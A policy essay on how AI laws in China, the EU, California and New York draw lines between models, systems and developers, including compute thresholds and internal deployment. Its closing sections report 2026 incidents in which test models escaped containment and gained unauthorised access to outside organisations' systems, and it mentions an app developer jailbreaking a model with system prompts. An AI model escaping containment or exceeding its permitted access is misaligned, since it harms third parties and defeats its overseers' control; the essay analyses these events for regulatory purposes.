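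The Yuyao judge said that the defendants had "trained" the model into a tool for crime. Rewriting a prompt is not training in the technical sense, and Sun and colleagues would class it as a change to the system rather than the model. But the court's reasoning does not depend on the word "trained", because the court asked who controlled the output, not which component had changed.

In both cases the duty fell on the people who built the app. Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* adds that AlienChat's developers had illegally connected foreign models without a security assessment or registration. AlienChat shut down when the police arrested the developers in April 2024. This removed the prompts and app design that the court later blamed, but left the foreign model unchanged. Three months after the arrests, the leader of the Yuyao group came across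 a foreign sex chatbot and decided to build a similar one. Prosecuting an app's developers stops that app, but other developers can still misuse a model with weak restrictions in the same way.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority issued a temporary order against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting and processing personal data to train the underlying algorithms, and that the service did not verify users' ages. ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April, after OpenAI gave people more information about how it used their data and more ways to exercise their rights.

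The order applied to the service, but only one of the two faults, the missing age check, was in the service. A company can fix that by adding a check to its software. If it used personal data unlawfully in training, the effects are in the model's parameters, and a notice on the website does not change them. Sun and colleagues observe that OpenAI never publicly said whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training. An Italian whose old blog posts were in that data gained new rights against OpenAI, but the company may have kept using a model trained on those posts.

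OpenAI was responsible for both the model and the service, so the authority did not have to decide which one it was regulating. It would have had to decide if, for example, an Italian newspaper had offered the chatbot under a licence from OpenAI. The newspaper could have closed the chatbot or stopped it from looking up personal data, but it could not have retrained the model.

The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. A fine may make a company more careful about the next model's training data, but it does not remove anything from the current model.

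### Clearview AI's algorithm and database

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces. It copied photographs from public websites, including social networks, and used such pictures to train a facial recognition algorithm. The algorithm converts each face into a list of numbers, often called a faceprint. When a customer uploads a photograph of a face, the search engine compares that face's faceprint with those in the company's database, which contained more than 50 billion facial images by 2024.

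Regulators in several countries held that this violated people's privacy. Clearview answered that its algorithm was neutral and separate from the database. The technical part of that defence is correct by Sun and colleagues' criteria, because the algorithm is a model and the faceprints are data that the system consults. But the criteria do not show that Clearview may use either of them, and Sun and colleagues consider the status of faceprints a separate legal question.

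Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia decided that faceprints are biometric data because they remain linked to identifiable people, and Clearview may not operate there. In the United States, Clearview settled with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022 without admitting liability. The settlement bars it from giving most private companies access to its database, and from giving anyone in Illinois access until 2027. Clearview may still sell its algorithm without the database.

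Clearview controlled both the algorithm and the database and was responsible for complying everywhere, but the American settlement restricted only the database. That removes much of the danger, because a shop cannot identify a customer with the algorithm alone. It would have to build its own collection of faces, which would be far smaller than Clearview's 50 billion. The settlement does not address the complaint that Clearview trained the algorithm on people's photographs, because the company can still sell that algorithm.

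This case is weak evidence that definitions determine outcomes, because Sun and colleagues attribute the differences between countries mainly to privacy laws. But the American settlement shows that a company whose product can be easily separated into two parts may be able to keep selling one after losing the use of the other.

### Agents as systems

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that an AI agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says "typically" because the Act has no separate category for agents and people use the word "agent" for many different things.

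Suppose a small firm builds an agent that books business trips. It licenses a general-purpose model and adds a browser, a memory and access to a company credit card. The firm is the provider of the system, so it must follow the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and, since 2 August 2026, its transparency rules for AI that interacts with people. The company that trained the model has the duties the Act places on model providers. If the model carries systemic risk, those duties include considering how autonomously it can act and how others may use it in agents.

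The Commission also says that a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a model with systemic risk. This makes the boundary less clear than the one Sun and colleagues propose. A browser is part of the firm's system, but the model's skill at using it can't be observed without one, so the model's developer also has to build some scaffolding to assess the model properly. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and is paying for outside help with evaluating their safety.

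### Moving a safeguard or a skill

A model developer can often choose whether to train a safeguard into the weights or put it in separate software. If it trains the model to refuse to help people stalk a former partner, every product built on the model inherits the refusal, although an app developer may be able to undo it, as AlienChat's developer did with a different restriction. A separate filter protects only the products that run it. If the model developer offers the model only through its own servers, it can apply the filter there. If it publishes the weights, customers can leave the filter out, and any protection then has to come from the companies that build apps.

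EU law limits how far a developer can shed duties in this way. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk wherever the safeguards are, and the Code of Practice lists filters and staged access among the suitable measures. Providers of less powerful general-purpose models have no equivalent duty. If one of them moves a safeguard out of the weights, the maker of a high-risk app built on the model must still meet the requirements for its system, but the Act may not oblige anyone to replace the safeguard in an ordinary app.

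A company can also add a new skill outside the model. If it wants its chatbot to answer questions about tenancy law, it can fine-tune the model on court judgments, or leave the model unchanged and connect a database of judgments. The one-third rule counts only training compute, so connecting a database of any size cannot make the company the provider of a new model. Few companies will choose a database for that reason, since most fine-tuning uses far less compute than the limit.

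Some lawyers would instead judge modifications by their type. Hacker and Holweg (2025), whose proposal Sun and colleagues discuss, classify system prompts and retrieval as insubstantial changes. They count jailbreaking (getting a model past its own restrictions) as a substantial change. AlienChat's developers used system prompts to jailbreak a model, so their work would fall into both groups.

### The case against a narrow definition

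If a model is only weights and architecture, app developers are responsible for everything they add. This worked in the AlienChat case, because the people who wrote the prompts knew what the prompts were for. It works less well for the firm with the travel agent, whose four programmers may have no idea how a licensed model behaves in the two-hundredth step of a task, or what it will do if someone tries to trick it through a website. The model's developer has more researchers, more computing power and reports from thousands of other customers, but only the four programmers know that they have given the agent a credit card with a €20,000 limit.

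Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "model" is deliberately narrow. If it is too narrow for a law's purpose, they want legislators to extend the duties explicitly instead of stretching the word. The EU has done this for models with systemic risk, whose providers must consider agentic use, but not for other models. Sun and colleagues would also revise or abandon the boundary between model and system if it stopped matching real differences in control. Their priority is that an identifiable company bears each duty.

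Sun and colleagues do not want packaging to change a company's status, so under their approach a company that sells a model bundled with filters and prompts is still a model provider. Developers' own labels are a poor guide to whether something is a model or a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers product-level safety filtering.

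They agree with a proposal by Chin and Holtman (2025) that the provider of a new model should state in its documentation exactly where the model ends. The firm with the travel agent would then at least know which parts its supplier had tested. But a provider that draws its own boundary can exclude the parts that are hardest to test. Regulators would have to check whether anyone had taken responsibility for those parts, and they could reasonably start with the documentation.

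## California and New York from model rules to developer rules

When rules apply to companies instead of models, regulators have less need to decide where one model ends and another begins. California and New York have moved part of the way towards such rules since 2024, but their laws still apply only once someone has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The successive texts differ in which related models they cover and in how a developer's size affects its duties.

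### SB 1047 and the price of compute

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill would have required developers of "covered models" to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor each year and be able to shut a model down completely. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created another one if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and more than $10 million.

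Developers had to calculate the cost of training from average cloud prices at the start of training, so falling prices would have narrowed the bill's scope. Suppose 10²⁶ FLOP cost $100 million. The bill would cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs $150 million. If prices halve, the same model costs $75 million and the bill no longer covers it. A developer slightly above the threshold could therefore have avoided the duties by waiting for prices to fall, without changing its model's design.

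The original developer also had to take reasonable care that copies and modified versions, which the bill called derivatives, did not cause mass casualties or similar harm. But a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to stop it refusing dangerous requests, unless another clause applied, such as the one on copies combined with other software. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) summarises the June 2024 draft, which did not have the $10 million condition, so the gap was probably an accident of late drafting.

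In his veto message, Newsom objected to the focus on size and warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" (reproduced in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

### SB 53's running total

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It has the same compute threshold as its predecessor, so it also leaves out small models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers therefore can't avoid the threshold by training a model in stages. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and improves it a year later with another 3 × 10²⁵, the improved version crosses the threshold.

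SB 53 sets no minimum training cost for models, and it covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and designed for general output. A protein-design model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of $200 million would have fallen under SB 1047 but is probably outside SB 53.

SB 53 is also easier on companies that modify someone else's model than SB 1047 would have been. A company apparently counts as a "frontier developer" under SB 53 only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An outside firm could therefore add 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to another company's frontier model and have no duties, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The wording is not entirely clear, and the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are in scope.

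Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish a short report on each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A "large frontier developer" must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature raised this threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns.

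Developers have much less to gain from avoiding SB 53 than they would have had from avoiding SB 1047, so few would weaken a flagship model to escape the newer law. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or $20 million if the compute cost $200 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. As the legislature noted in its findings, the major developers had also already taken on SB 53's main duty voluntarily.

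### Distilled models in New York

New York's legislature tried to include some of the small models. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models made by knowledge distillation. In distillation, a developer has a large trained model, the teacher, answer many prompts. The developer then trains a smaller model, the student, to give the same answers or to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. The student acquires much of the teacher's skill at the tasks in the prompts without repeating the teacher's training, and it costs less to run.

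An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website defines distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, describes much the same definition in the version that the governor first signed. A developer could have avoided this definition by training a student model as large as its teacher, or by using reinforcement learning in which the teacher only scored the student's answers. It could also have argued that a student good at programming but poor at everything else did not have similar capabilities.

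The June version of the RAISE Act covered a distilled model if its compute cost more than $5 million (Justine Gluck, Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, so the clause would mainly have covered the small models of large laboratories. A start-up that spent $8 million on distilling another company's flagship model would legally have made a "frontier model", but it would have had no duties until it made its thirteenth model at that cost.

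Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the distillation clause and the dollar thresholds for compute, and added California's revenue test. Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That complaint does not explain why the amendments removed the distillation clause in particular. The simplest explanation is that New York was copying California's law, which had no such clause. In a later edition of the comparison, Gluck describes the two laws' scopes as identical, except that New York exempts academic research at universities and requires a link to the state.

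To see the effect, suppose compute costs $10 million per 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer with $2 billion in revenue has trained the following family of models.

| Model | Training | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP ($200 million) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Upgraded flagship | A further 4 × 10²⁵ ($40 million) | Covered as a new model | Probably covered | Covered |
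| Older model, improved later | 8 × 10²⁵, then 3 × 10²⁵ ($110 million in total) | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Mini, distilled from the flagship | 10²⁵ ($10 million) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Nano, distilled from the flagship | 2 × 10²⁴ ($2 million) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The mini's status under SB 53 may depend on how the developer distilled it from the flagship. Some developers make a mini by cutting parts out of the flagship's network and retraining what remains. An authority could argue that such a mini is a modification of a "preceding foundation model" and add the flagship's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the mini's total. That argument would not work for a mini that started with random parameters, even if the two minis behaved identically.

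The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 without the distillation clause. Hochul signed the original only on condition that the legislature amend it, so the clause is very unlikely to have changed how companies build small models.

### The example of o1-mini

While New York was still debating distillation, policy analyst Dean Ball and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that legislators should regulate large AI developers as companies instead of using models as the trigger, at least for the risks of the most advanced systems. Ball had joined the White House science office before the paper came out.

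Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, whose first versions OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of the leading models of the time at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

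Rough arithmetic supports them. They cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at 100 billion parameters, though they warn the figure could be wrong. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With 36 trillion tokens, the amount used to train one of the European Commission's reference models, it would reach 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would have to add more than three times that amount to reach 10²⁶, but estimates from early 2025 put all post-training at 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute.

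The example shows that a model far below the threshold can be very capable, but it is not evidence that OpenAI made o1-mini small for legal reasons. Small models are cheaper to run, which is reason enough to build them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not suggest that the bill influenced OpenAI's decision.

Models like o1 also do better when they have more time to think about a question. This thinking takes computation, but it isn't training, so neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 counts it. A developer planning a model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train it with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and let it think for longer on each request. The developer would then pay for the extra thinking every time someone used the model. This might suit a research tool with a few thousand expert users, but for a chatbot with millions of users it would be an expensive way to avoid SB 53.

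### What to include in the count

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can define training compute well enough for a law. They ask whether the computation a model uses to generate its own training data should count, and whether a developer should count part of a training run twice if the run fails and repeats that part from an earlier checkpoint. Some future models may keep learning while customers use them, which would blur the line between training and use. A covered model might also discover a better architecture that lets the developer train a powerful successor with little compute.

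SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after their paper appeared, settles little of this. It explicitly includes reinforcement learning, which weakens one of their objections, but it does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. Continuous learning might be a "material modification", but the compute count for the successor with the new architecture would start again from zero, because the law does not count the research that led to it. The European Commission's guidelines are more detailed and count most private synthetic data. A developer near a threshold could therefore get different answers from the same training records.

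Ball and Ramakrishnan feared the same disagreement among American states. California and New York currently use almost identical definitions, but these could still diverge because New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend new definitions to the legislature every year from 2027, but it cannot adopt them itself.

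### Products made of several models

Modular designs create a harder problem for compute thresholds. Many AI products divide a task among several agents that work in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of mini models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also describe a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without any dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has such data. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could get biological information from the weaker model and use it.

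When only the agent was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 53 gives the agent's developer some reason to consider the pair, because the law counts harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the frontier model materially contributed. If both models are below the threshold, the law does not apply. A regulator might argue that the pair is a single model, since SB 53 defines a model as a kind of system, but the rule for counting compute refers to "the original training run" and does not provide for adding separate runs together.

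Splitting a model can therefore take a product outside SB 53, provided the parts work well enough together. A developer planning one model of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP could instead train two specialised models of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and connect them with a router. Even annual revenue of $50 billion would not bring the developer under the law, because revenue only determines how much a frontier developer has to do, and a company without a frontier model is not a frontier developer.

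### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a different trigger. A company would be a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one, on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". This means developing or training advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of general abilities comparable to human cognition. They present the amount as an illustration too, and legislators could choose a different sum, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute test.

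Under the spending trigger, the number of models a developer builds does not affect whether the law applies. Spending $1.2 billion counts the same whether it goes to one model or forty small ones. The trigger adds up all of a single company's development spending, which also resolves the questions about which compute to count, because failed runs, synthetic data and research into new architectures all cost money.

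A law that covers developers rather than individual models would still not be neutral between designs if its duties applied to each model. If each model required $2 million of tests, forty small models would cost a developer $80 million and one large model $2 million, which would give it a strong reason to merge them. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this by attaching the duties to the company as well. They suggest that a developer might report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

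This would also cover dangers that no test of a model can find. A company might guard its algorithms so badly that a foreign government steals them, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some rules about uses, but not as the main safeguard, because a customer can rarely detect a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training.

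SB 53 combines model rules and developer rules. A model triggers the law, the developer's revenue determines how strict the requirements are, and the framework that a large developer publishes describes the company's procedures as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called a model trigger with company-wide duties a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 doesn't go that far, because its framework covers only frontier models. The flagship's developer therefore has no duty to include the mini in its framework.

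### Which companies each test would miss

The two tests select different companies, as four invented ones show.

| Company | SB 53 | More than $1 billion spent on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion in revenue, $2 billion spent on AI research, largest model 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No duties | Covered |
| No revenue, $2 billion spent on AI research, one model of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic duties | Covered |
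| $600 million in revenue, $400 million spent on AI research, one model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | All duties | Not covered |
| $100 million in revenue, $80 million spent on AI research, one distilled model of 10²⁵ FLOP | No duties | Not covered |

A weakness of SB 53 is that its stricter duties apply only to companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Investors can fund years of frontier research before a company sells anything, and the lack of revenue does not make its models safer. Even a company that passes the threshold in February has until the following January before the stricter duties apply.

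The company with the distilled model is harder to regulate under either approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their proposal will be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the leaders. They suggest that a separate company-based regime might work if a manageable number of firms had such abilities. Otherwise, they suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, and they admit that on the wider question "we do not have any very good answer". The legislators behind SB 53 also noted that smaller companies' models might one day require additional legislation. New York's original distillation clause would not have solved the problem, because of its $100 million condition.

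### Affiliates, spin-offs and contractors

When a rule applies to companies instead of models, developers have an incentive to split the company instead of the model. A developer with a research budget of $1.5 billion could divide it between two subsidiaries to stay under a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking regulators look for common control, labour law can treat several companies as one integrated enterprise, and courts can sometimes hold owners liable when they have abused the corporate form. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier. SB 1047 had gone further by requiring courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged themselves to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate enforcement.

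This works well for subsidiaries but less well for independent companies. SB 53 adds an affiliate's revenue to the developer's only if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. A technology group that provides most of a laboratory's money and computing power without controlling it would presumably not be an affiliate, so its revenue would not count.

SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but does not expressly add up their compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another continues training it with 5 × 10²⁵. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company has used 10²⁶ itself. The final RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which SB 53's definitions do not. New York could therefore treat the two companies as a single developer if they had planned the work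 together.

A real spin-off, unlike a new subsidiary, requires the parent to give up control. New York will also have some information about such deals, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it when ownership of a frontier model changes hands. The statement lists the developer's main owners, which for a privately held company means anyone with a stake of at least 5 percent. An earlier draft made anyone who bought all the rights to a finished model the responsible developer, so a company could not have escaped the duties by selling its model to a shell company and leaving nobody responsible.

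Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would be hardest to apply when a company uses a contractor. If the company pays a contractor $1.1 billion to develop a model, the payment is presumably spending on AI research, and the law covers the customer. If the contractor instead develops the model at its own risk and sells a licence, the customer has bought a product. Suppose the contractor spends $700 million a year and the customer spends $600 million on adapting the model. Together they have spent $1.3 billion, but neither reaches the $1 billion threshold. This is an ordinary way to buy software and need not be an attempt to avoid the law, and a court would have no obvious ground for treating the two companies as one.

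Accounting would create smaller disputes, such as whether an engineer who improves a chatbot's memory is doing research or routine product work. A company close to the $1 billion threshold would prefer to call it product work. Training compute is also hard to define, but managers have more room for judgement when they classify spending than when they count operations.

### Compute as a first filter

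SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria are part of the case for keeping a compute threshold as a first filter.

Compute does well on the first two, because developers reserve chips for large training runs in advance. A small company planning runs far below 10²⁶ FLOP can tell that the law does not apply to it without examining its accounts or asking who controls its investors. Planned spending is also known in advance, but a company can revise its budget later. The previous year's revenue is easy to establish and often audited, but it is weak evidence of what the company is building.

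Outsiders can't easily check compute or research spending. Developers seldom publish both a model's size and its training data, and SB 53 does not require them to disclose training compute. A company's accounts might not separate frontier research from other software development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law often relies on proxies and that the most powerful future models will probably exceed any threshold set today. They object that a fixed threshold will also cover too many other models. The committee's analysis of SB 53 cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. SB 53's revenue test limits the burden of this growth on small companies, which have only the basic duties, but it does not cover capable models below the threshold. To cover those, California would need an additional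 test, such as one based on spending, distillation or, as the committee suggests, what a model can do.

### Little evidence of redesign, and a threat from Washington

Outsiders would struggle to notice if SB 53 had led developers to keep models just below 10²⁶ FLOP, because developers above that threshold do not have to disclose their compute totals and those below it do not have to report at all.

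The state laws may not last, which makes redesigning models even less attractive to companies. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In March 2026, Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and advised developers to keep complying until Congress or the courts acted. If a law is overturned, a company can remove its risk framework from its website that day, but if it trained a smaller flagship model to stay under 10²⁶ FLOP, it has to train a new one.

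## AI used inside the company and rules triggered by release

California and New York impose duties on a developer once it has trained a large enough model, even if nobody outside the company uses it. The EU's AI Act is a product law, and its duties normally begin when a provider sells, releases or starts using a product. Developers often give a new model to their own staff weeks or months before releasing it to the public, to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Researchers call this internal deployment, and nobody has settled whether the Act applies to it. The question became practical in 2026, when models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing got into the systems of outside organisations.

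### Placing on the market and putting into service

Under the Act, "placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. A provider makes it available by supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union".

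The term "putting into service" applies only to AI systems. An insurer in Vienna that builds a claims checker for its own staff puts a system into service without selling anything. The Act has no equivalent term for a developer's use of its own general-purpose model, which is the main reason to think such a model stays out of scope until its release.

A restricted release is different from internal use. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to 40 large technology firms so they could fix security weaknesses before attackers found them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. A company that supplies a model to a few chosen customers in the EU, even for free, has probably placed it on the market there.

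### Why internal use may count

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, sets out the arguments on both sides. Article 2(1) could cover a system that a developer uses only internally if any of the following is true:

- The developer puts the system into service for its own use in the Union.
- Staff in the Union use the system, which makes the company a deployer there.
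- The system runs outside the Union, but people in the Union use its output.

An American developer could respond by blocking its Dublin office from using an internal research agent. That would remove the first two grounds, but the third would still apply if engineers there used the agent's results.

For models, the best argument that the rules cover internal use rests on Recital 97. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. This would cover most internal use, because a model without tools or an interface is of little use even to its developer. One of Pistillo's examples is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of Gemini.

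Another argument is that "placing on the market" includes supplying a model for use in the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since their examples include a model "used for internal processes". Pistillo is less sure of it, because it removes most of the difference between the Act's two terms.

Recital 97 also exempts a provider's own model from the model duties if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil therefore answers "Generally, no" when asked whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally. But under the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so Weil's answer fits a bank with a modest in-house model better than it fits OpenAI.

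### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model from the Act until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Under Article 3(63), a model used for research, development or prototyping before its release does not count as a general-purpose model.

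Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering work on a model but not work done with it. On this reading, a company can train and test a new model under the exemption, but loses the exemption once its engineers start using the model to write the company's code. The exemption would then be consistent with the rest of the Act, because it would end when the model is put into service.

The exemption in Article 2(6) is narrower than it looks, since a recital treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research. Pistillo distinguishes the two using EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and counts scaling up production as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers trained to misbehave so that they could study it would be exempt, but an agent that makes the company's chips run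 faster would not. The analogy is limited because scientific research can be enormous in scale, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and a general discovery about how networks learn may be used in a product the following year.

Because Article 2(6) exempts "AI systems or AI models", a developer could also put a general-purpose model inside scaffolding built only for scientific research and claim the exemption for the system. Pistillo leaves open whether this would work.

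These provisions may help university researchers less than they expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act could apply to academics who publish models or code online alongside their papers. A doctoral student who uploads a small model could therefore come under the Act, while a company that keeps a far more capable model on its own servers does not.

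### What the developers were testing in the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models in the test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to MLex (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations while working in or with another company's test environment. Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

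The legal position depends on what exactly the developer was testing.

| Unit under test | Argument that the Act applies | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on the EU market | The provider already has duties for the model's whole lifecycle | The accident happened in a test, not in the product customers use |
| A model awaiting release | The duties begin with the first large training run | Article 2(8) exempts testing before release |
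| A model the developer never releases | The developer may have put it into service inside an internal system | Testing alone may not count as first use |
| The test system, meaning the model with its tools and environment | The developer may have put it into service for its own use | Its only purpose was testing |

Whether a company has duties for an unreleased model may depend on whether it later releases the model. If OpenAI tests a model in July and releases it in October, it probably had duties in July. But if an accident during testing leads it to cancel the model, it can argue that the model was never covered. The Commission told Soares that the systemic-risk duties cover a model's entire lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run. That does not answer the objection that the duties apply only if the model reaches the market at some point.

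In *The five-day gap*, the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron argues that the right unit for regulating a model is "the whole system through which it can act", not the model itself. This fits the Hugging Face incident well, because a test environment's failure to contain a model is a fault in the system around it. But the Act's rules on systemic risk apply to providers of models.

The Commission told MLex (2026) in September that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as market placement, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover such accidents, because the risk comes from a model's existence, not its release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute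 argued that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that escapes into the real world. That is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but the text supports it less, since a company that meant to run a closed test did not choose to test in real-world conditions.

Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report on an accident in May, when models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Act required that report, it applied to at least some accidents in testing.

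Another case fits the reporting rules less well. In the spring, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. OpenAI later filed a report, but The Next Web could not establish under which duty (*OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that the wiki incident is not clearly either (*OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

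### The Commission's powers and the expected investigations

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine.

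Lawyers disagree about how far the power over market access extends. Soares describes it as a power to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. The disagreement hardly matters for an internal model, which is not on the market and so cannot be withdrawn from it. The Commission would have to demand changes to the company's own practices. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that these could include limits on models' internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

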